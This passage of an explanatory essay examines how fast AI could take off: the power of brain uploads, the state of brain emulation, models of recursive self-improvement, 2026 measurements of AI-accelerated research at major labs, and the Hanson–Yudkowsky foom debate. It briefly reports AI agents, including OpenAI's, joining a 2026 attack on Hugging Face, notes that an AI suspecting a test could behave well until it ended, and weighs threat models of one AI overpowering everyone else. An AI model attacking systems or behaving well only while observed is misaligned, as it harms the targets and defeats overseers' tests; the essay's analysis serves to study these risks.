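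Bugmaster was sceptical here too, arguing that many extremely competent people already hold powerful positions and none of them controls the world, and that political and military power gets harder to gather the more of it you have. The writer answered that uploads would have advantages no human conspiracy has had, such as a very low cost of living and less reason to betray one another.

Another critic asked why nobody else would have the same technology. He added that the copies would soon be more like identical twins than one person, and that coordinating thousands of them would be only slightly easier than coordinating thousands of strangers. Defenders could also seize the copies' money, ban any hardware capable of running them and, as a last resort, destroy it. The writer called the ban an excellent idea but warned that it might come too late if a lot of suitable hardware already existed.

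He eventually conceded that without some kind of foom, many competing uploads were more likely than one ruler. The result would be something like Hanson's economy, which he thought was just as dangerous and said he would hate to live in.

His tenfold speed is doubtful as well. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the chips running an upload would have to update all its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and finish each update before starting the next. On 20,000 chips, the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per update, but running at ten times human speed allows only 10. This limit applies to a faithful simulation of the brain's biology on these chips, and a more compact kind of upload might avoid it.

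### Whether it is safer to upload people soon

How many people could run the first uploads depends partly on when uploads arrive. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that earlier is probably safer, because slower processors would make the effects more gradual. Hanson had made a similar argument 20 years before. If politicians delay uploading, the hardware overhang grows, and so does the starting power of the first uploads.

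Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More uploads would then exist at the start, which would presumably make it harder for any one to dominate.

Much of their assessment depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, uploads have to pay for computing time, and emulation looks comparatively safe. If processing power is easy to steal, uploads could multiply without earning anything, and their arrival would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries. Publishing the technology would make it safer in the first case, but might make it more dangerous in the second. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards openness, but the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of AI agents joined, makes that position harder to defend, although breaking into a company's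 computers is easier than keeping control of them for months.

Another objection to hurrying, made in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is that researchers can't reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which AI developers could use to build more dangerous AI. This worry is reasonable in principle, but the effect may be tiny. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward human-level AI by about a day.

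### Known motives in an unfamiliar situation

Nobody can yet reliably tell what goals an AI has picked up in training, but an upload begins with the motives of a particular person, whom others may have known for decades. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* suggests that this could make an upload easier to align, meaning to give it goals that are good for people. It adds that Yudkowsky considers emulations probably safer than other AI, though unlikely to come first.

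The same page warns that an upload might amass a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt humans. A person's good behaviour before uploading is limited evidence of how the upload would behave, because other people could refuse them then, and nobody has ever had a million copies of themselves or thought five times as fast as everyone around them. Shulman proposes observing how copies behave in staged situations. That would help, but an upload that suspected a test could behave well until it was over, as a trained AI could.

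The copy also has to be accurate. Common antidepressants alter people's emotions, and a small genetic difference in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. Slight errors in an emulation might do the same or worse, and the 2026 memo suggests that an uploaded person could be "effectively drunk or insane". It also argues that AI developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model and have put much more work into making one safe. They do have that access, but it did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. An accurate upload of a carefully chosen person still seems safer than a language model at the start, though that advantage would shrink as the upload's power grew.

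Even a trustworthy upload might not be a lasting solution. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, the researcher Anna Salamon described emulation as a possible help in building safe AI, but not as a stable place to stop. Bostrom likewise expects a second, possibly dangerous transition from uploads to AI that runs more efficiently than any copy of a brain.

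### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

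By that standard, nobody has faithfully emulated a whole animal. The closest work is on small ones, as the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues shows:

| Animal | Map of the wiring | Recording of individual neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | Complete, from about ten worms | About half the neurons at once | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Large parts of the brain | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
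| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre | About a million neurons, or 1% | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified tests of scale |

Mapping neurons is getting much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. Max Schons writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate was at least $7 billion and up to 17 years. At the new price of about $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

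A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to make an upload. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something more limited. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons wired like a real fly's. A handful of them set the virtual fly's direction and speed, and separate software trained to imitate flies moves its legs. Eon's team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

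Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that random signals could also make a body like this one look like a walking fly. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants developers to check whether the neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. That is a fair test, and the video doesn't show whether Eon's model would pass it. Still, the brain model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming before anyone gave it a body, so the wiring has some value by itself.

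A new map of a male fly's nervous system led to many stunts later in the year, including a model of a fly brain that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that the model's maker had trained it on a single track and that it made little use of its visual input. He wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or the delay before a signal arrives.

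Learning is the missing ability that matters most for judging how dangerous an upload would be. The most advanced worm model can move but can't learn, because its connections never change. To find out how connections change, scientists would need to watch them in a living brain over hours or days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. A human upload with the same limitation might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not remember a plan long enough to carry it out.

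### The case that uploading is impossible

Some critics think no amount of progress will make uploading possible. One argued on LessWrong that everything about the body affects thought, even its temperature, and that nobody could measure all the body's molecules without destroying it. A commenter replied that people remain themselves when a room warms by a degree, so whatever makes them who they are must survive small disturbances, which should make it easier to measure. Similarly, engineers can emulate a computer chip without mapping every atom.

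The critic also held that large parts of the personality lie outside the brain. But people who become paralysed from the neck down are still recognizably the same people, which suggests that the brain holds most of what matters.

In his most technical objection, he doubted that anyone could confirm that an upload matched the original, because computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell whether any two programs will always behave alike. That proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers can still test a particular program until they trust it, as they do with the software that flies aircraft. Some doubt about a copied mind would always remain, especially over many years.

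These objections matter a great deal to anyone considering being uploaded, but less to how dangerous an upload would be. A flawed copy that could still learn, plan and multiply might be as powerful as a perfect one and harder to predict.

Timing is a better reason to worry less about uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes Schons, who gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation and warns that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts human-level AI well before then. Even with such AI's help, it estimates that an upload would probably take at least another year, because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice. The first upload would then be no smarter than the AIs that already existed, and far more expensive to copy.

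## How fast AI can improve AI

Once copies of an AI fill the available computers, further growth depends on new hardware or more efficient software. Yudkowsky expected a foom to be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Whether this could happen depends largely on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### An explosion of intelligence or of speed

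The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good argued that each machine would design a more intelligent one, but his argument doesn't establish how fast intelligence would grow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

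In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a series of premises. In the final step, AI that surpasses every human leads "soon after" to AI far beyond human level, barring exceptions such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the research. Chalmers cautiously takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument without expecting a foom. If the last step took decades, people would also have time to decide to prevent it.

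Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose two years of design work doubles the speed of computers. If the designers are AIs running on those computers, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so any number of doublings fits into four years. These AIs would get faster but no more intelligent, whereas in a pure intelligence explosion they would get more intelligent but take just as long over each new design. The two could also combine. If each round made the AI twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, ten rounds would make it about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent.

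Yudkowsky gave a version of the speed argument in 1996, in an essay he later marked as obsolete. The argument's weak point is that chips have to be manufactured as well as designed. If manufacturing took six months per generation however fast the designers thought, ten doublings would take about nine years instead of four. The later doublings would each take little more than six months, so growth would be ordinary exponential growth. Better software needs no new factory, so recent arguments for a very fast takeoff focus on software.

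### Effort against difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the problem into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

An AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Suppose an AI works on itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to its intelligence, growth is linear. If the difficulty falls, growth is faster than exponential. The formula is close to a definition, but it shows that a forecaster needs evidence about difficulty as well as effort.

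Research effort can rise steeply without self-improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AIs that companies can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency grows tenfold.

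Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AIs supply one unit, growing 25-fold a year. Total effort grows by 28% in the first year, nearly sixfold in the second and 21-fold in the third. Both growth rates stay constant, so the total accelerates only because the AIs' share of the effort rises from about 1% to nearly all of it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics that don't depend on slow experiments. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. That pace would badly strain people's ability to respond, even if many companies and countries shared the progress and no single AI pulled ahead.

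### When research pays for more research

A simple model shows whether software research could keep accelerating with no new hardware. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips. *Software efficiency* is the amount of useful AI work those chips can do, and r is the number of times it doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

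Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is exactly 1, doubling the total research effort doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so each doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the total effort multiplies the workforce by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling needs twice the work, so it takes 2/2.3 as long as the previous one, or 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.74-fold and the next doubling takes 15% longer.

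The same model gives the time for each doubling of software efficiency, which is 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next nine go like this:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
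| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2 days | 15 months |

Ten doublings are a 1,000-fold improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI training becomes more efficient by about that much over a decade.

Researchers at Forethought, including Tom Davidson, estimated in 2025 that r was around 1.2 but could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. They based this partly on how much past research effort had improved various kinds of software. The range covers every row of the table, so the process could either accelerate or slow down. Presumably r would also fall as researchers used up the best ideas.

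An r above 1 is not enough for a foom. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, progress accelerates, but a 1,000-fold improvement, or about ten doublings, still takes three years. The initial pace matters just as much. If AIs did research ten times as fast from the start, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. The same improvement would then take about 15 months with r at 0.8, much less than the three years it takes at the slower pace with r at 1.2. A company that could put millions of copies to work from the start might therefore improve its software very quickly, even if each doubling took longer than the last.

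An r below 1 also matters less if hardware keeps growing. In the model, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of hardware, or four times if r is 0.8. OpenAI's computing power was doubling every six months in 2024 and 2025. If that continued, AIs did all the research and r was 0.8, the efficiency of its software would eventually double about every six or seven weeks. The growth of hardware would limit the speed of software progress, but that progress would still be extremely fast.

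### Whether experiments would run short of chips

In the model, research consists entirely of thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training trial models, and those experiments need the same chips that run the AIs. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. If experiments took up half of research time and nothing could shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of research.

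Davidson and others reply that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many trials of that kind. AIs could also find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small tests. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and tests at the largest scale don't come to need less computing, because companies keep making the largest models larger.

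In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies' staff and computing power to study whether researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They found that researchers could do so easily if only the number of experiments mattered, but hardly at all if experiments had to keep up with the size of the largest models.

Evidence from inside OpenAI is also mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI described computing power as a "gating factor" that might become more important as other obstacles shrink. When it restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model in August, its researchers' use of chips for training experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had many other uses for the chips. But according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют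 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. That makes seven chips with the agents worth about ten without them, which suggests that AI labour can already replace some computing power.

In autumn 2026 METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress over the following 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this finding. The chip shortage probably makes an explosion slower than the simple model implies, but nobody has shown that it prevents one.

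### A new kind of AI on one graphics card

AI capabilities might rise suddenly even if AI does none of the research. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that reaches superintelligence with surprisingly little computing power.

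His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. The same design that served our ancestors on the savannah also enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists still don't know how it works. So there is a powerful and fairly simple learning method that AI developers haven't found.

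Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could learn to think at human level and human speed on about one gaming graphics card. Once it was clearly on the way to general intelligence, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, whereas AI 2027 estimates millions of person-years for the same gap. He thinks the AI would go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and that a single training run might cover most of that rise.

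Byrnes expects so little work at the end because nearly all the difficulty comes earlier. A language model quickly becomes useful by imitating human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. It would therefore look unimpressive until its learning method was almost right. After that, developers could quickly make it larger and faster and run more copies of it. Byrnes argues that a slow takeoff would require an obstacle that took a long time to remove, and he can't think of one.

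Much of this speed comes from existing starting power. If each AI needs only one graphics card, Byrnes expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them, so the discovery would immediately create a hardware overhang. It would also weaken defences that rely on monitoring large data centres, because Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train such an AI.

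Critics answered that an inefficient version of the algorithm would come first. It might need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, but large companies have that much and would use the algorithm anyway, perhaps combined with language models. People would then have a year or more of increasingly useful systems before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Go programs, for instance, took years to pass through the range of human skill, and some learned from human games. One commenter added that evolution works in small steps that are each useful, so parts of the brain's method should be useful before the whole is complete.

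Byrnes replied that the early versions wouldn't do anything that language models couldn't already do, so hardly anyone would notice. Another commenter defended him by comparing the brain to a modern steam engine. Inventors developed the engine gradually from cruder working machines, but someone copying a finished one part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they became possible, though he offers a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. His view that language models are naturally limited to existing human knowledge looks weaker since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If language models keep making discoveries, a new algorithm will arrive when other AI is much more capable, which would make it harder for the algorithm's users to overpower everyone else.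 But a better algorithm is still possible, and one that arrived suddenly would give very little warning.

### Why ordinary automation might not cause a foom

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in 2023. He counts a rise as a foom only if one AI, or one group of AIs acting together, becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined while people are still mostly in charge. The rise must also be too fast for others to notice and stop it. Yudkowsky's definition leaves out how much time others have to respond.

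Barnett argues that an AI only slightly more capable than the best human engineers could not do this. Like Bugmaster's engineer in Rome, an AI working alone would first have to invent all the tools that a decisive technology such as molecular nanotechnology depends on. It would have to become vastly better than people at research before its rivals did.

Barnett thought that would require *effective compute* to grow more than 10,000-fold in one year. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the largest model, adjusted for software improvements. He saw no likely source for such a jump. Companies were already adding chips as fast as they could, which left little hardware overhang for a single developer to exploit, and most past progress had come from scale and many small insights rather than one great discovery.

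Figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* show how demanding his threshold is. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If training compute kept growing at that rate, software would have to supply a further 2,200-fold gain within the year, improving about seven times as fast as usual. An AI workforce that made research ten times faster would achieve this if experiments didn't slow the research.

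Barnett's other main argument is that weaker systems will probably transform the economy and displace people from positions of power before any AI can foom, because companies adopt AI quickly. Recursive self-improvement would then come too late to surprise a world run by humans. Regulation might slow this adoption, but he expects it to slow the development of more dangerous AI too.

Several commenters objected that a foom would be just as real if weaker AIs were in charge when it happened, and that those AIs would still have to prevent it. Another thought that an AI merely as smart as the best people would be enough if it could run in many copies. Davidson forecasts that a few tasks only people can do will hold back progress for years, until AI learns to do them. In his median scenario, software efficiency grows a million-fold and hardware efficiency a thousand-fold within a year of full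 automation. By then the economy would have grown by more than 10% a year for five years. This would meet Barnett's condition that ordinary automation comes first, but the jump would still be enormous.

The order Barnett expects also looks less certain than it did in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic used unreleased models to speed up its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first, so their research could take off before most of the economy has changed.

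### How much AI sped up research in 2026

AI companies now publish measurements that bear on these arguments. Some show only speed, meaning how much something improves over a period. Showing acceleration, which is an increase in that speed, takes at least three measurements, or rates from two separate periods.

In a November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on these tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This is rapid improvement, but two measurements can't show acceleration. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers might have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they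 had learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would have risen even without better models.

The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Percentage growth was slowing for the median researcher but speeding up among the heaviest users. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $7,000 to $11,000 to $23,000. However, spending measures the effort going into research rather than its output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also points out that greater research activity doesn't prove that science is moving faster.

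A better sign of self-improvement is where the ideas come from. With GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI's coding agent began working jointly with the researchers responsible for the first stage of training. Infobae reports that one of them credited the agent with key insights, and that another had an idea that worked well only after the agent suggested a change. For GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier, the researchers had credited people with every central idea. These are a few people's recollections, but they describe AI helping to come up with ideas, the step that researchers have found hardest to automate.

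Whether the models themselves are improving faster is a separate matter. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions, and Google DeepMind uses an index of 92 tests:

| Company | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
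|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own rate before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| OpenAI | 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for all companies | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 points a month before April 2026 | 0.118 points a month since | 1.3, not statistically significant |

The OpenAI row is the weakest evidence of acceleration, because it compares one company's index with the trend for the whole industry. A small difference between them might only reflect how OpenAI calculates its version of the index.

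Google DeepMind reported in October finding no significant overall speed-up in its research. A survey of 12 senior staff supported this conclusion, according to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely in September, up from 7.5% in April, but people still had to contribute to the rest. A speed-up that isn't statistically significant might still be real, and one would expect partial automation to produce a speed-up of about 30%. But DeepMind credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

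Six weeks later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he was speaking to the Financial Times about how Google had caught up with its rivals. Both statements can be true, since AI could do much of the work on a new model without making progress measurably faster. An executive's remark in an interview is also much weaker evidence than a measurement.

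The clearest sign of acceleration is at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

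The estimate is fragile. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier rate may have been unusually low, and the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that a single jump in spring 2026, with no lasting change in the rate, could still explain the data from released models. Continuing acceleration is the better explanation only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

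Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, overall progress might only double because of Amdahl's law. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about twice as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. Going beyond that would require speeding up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments or deciding which ideas to pursue.

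### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

METR's assessment immediately affected forecasts. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had published the AI 2027 scenario.

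They started from METR's figures and estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Several simple methods then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. Most of these methods assume no further speed-up from automation. One assumes that the models' *research taste*, their ability to choose worthwhile experiments, will keep improving at its recent rate. So speed alone could bring a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

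The full model adds the feedback from AI improving AI. Among the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the forecast later, because it excluded many simulations that had been growing even faster than the real figures suggest. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be real acceleration, but both numbers are estimates, and a modest error in either would change the trend a lot.

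The forecasters' own record is a reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. They had improved their method by measuring how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolating from that. Even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred three months later. Such a large surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also shows that the model was missing something, and they have not firmly established what it was.

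Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they have moved in the wrong direction. The influential charts of AI progress measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, using test problems that a computer can mark. Naam compares them with the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. Between June and October, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those charts or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Real research is messier than a test, so AI could improve quickly on the Epoch Capabilities Index while the need for human judgment continued to slow research. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the long-term trend, but Naam's measure is closer than any benchmark to the work that AI would have to take over.

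In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down.

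## Growing faster than everyone else

If AI made every company's research ten times faster, none of them would gain on its rivals. Because power is relative to the opposition, growth that everyone shares could change the world enormously and still leave no single AI able to defeat the rest. A project that speeds up alone could pull ahead at a much lower growth rate.

The earlier arithmetic treated the opponents' power as fixed. If they grow too, the AI gains on them only as fast as the ratio between its power and theirs rises:

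doubling time of the ratio = 1 / (1/AI's doubling time − 1/opponents' doubling time)

Suppose a project has a tenth of everyone else's combined power and doubles its power every four weeks. If the others don't grow, it needs 3.3 doublings to match them, which takes 13 weeks. If the others double every five weeks, the project's power relative to theirs doubles only every 20 weeks, and matching them takes 15 months. If they also double every four weeks, the project never catches up.

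Even if AI soon improves very fast, one AI may not become overwhelmingly powerful. That also depends on whether improvements stay inside the project that makes them, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about for years.

### A company that sells almost nothing

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the two writers' posts from 2008, which start with Hanson asking readers to imagine they are venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, selling only some minor patents, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

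The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and developed an early form of hypertext, and in 1968 it demonstrated video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Within a few years Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. He thought a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

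Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further growth. A better mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't make the programmer cleverer, whereas a self-improving AI becomes better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought this explained why Engelbart didn't take over the world as human brains had.

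Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks, common standards and trade tend to narrow it. When firms buy from one another, for example, the winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson noted that one form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread their benefits among many groups. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily between people than between early cells.

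Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. He added that resources differ in whether more than one party can use them. Many competitors can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them.

So Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mostly about which conditions would hold for AI. Because researchers in 2008 were proposing incompatible designs, Yudkowsky thought an AI would find it far easier to modify itself than to sell the modification to an AI built differently. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, and improvements to spread.

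### Who predicted better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores Yudkowsky and Hanson on predictions that could be checked around the time GPT-4 was released. It gives Yudkowsky two clear wins. He expected AI to arrive before uploads, and he dismissed Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, which Hanson had praised.

The essay sides with Hanson on three points. Developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer, so an improvement for one purpose often helps with others. People can also reuse parts of one network in another, for instance by connecting a language model to one that processes images. And computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

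Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson in their debate. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that surpassed centuries of human play without studying any human games. Hanson had argued that AI would need the knowledge humanity has built up, but he replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools of this kind. Language models have since supported Hanson's view about human knowledge, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

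Yudkowsky also argued that GPT-3, a single simple network with many abilities, had put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". Hanson had indeed expected AI to need a great deal of separately built knowledge. But the essay reports that a search of the debate found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would be so versatile.

Several readers disagreed with the scoring. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, since companies still train most new language models from scratch. Averaging weights wouldn't combine models from rival companies, because it needs nearly identical networks. Another reader thought Yudkowsky did better on how soon AI would matter and how general it would be, and Hanson did better on computing power and on large projects that sell their output to the world.

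The most important objection is that the essay may have tested the wrong thing. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that improves how it thinks, and in a neural network those improvements would be in the weights. The Transformer spread because people published it, but a company can keep its weights secret. Hanson was right about how improvements spread while people were making them, but that is only moderate evidence about a period when AIs do most of the research inside a few companies that have good reason to stop publishing.

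Secrecy has limits, however, because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one without seeing the weights, a technique called *distillation*. Hobbyists were doing this with GPT-4's answers in 2023. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation in November 2026. A company that wants to prevent copying entirely has to stop selling its best model, as UberTool would have, and give up the income.

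### What three months are worth

Shared growth can still concentrate power. Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, with one always three months ahead. Neither grows faster than the other in percentage terms. The leader's advantage is then:

advantage = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

| Doubling time of capability | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times the follower's capability |
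| Six months | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

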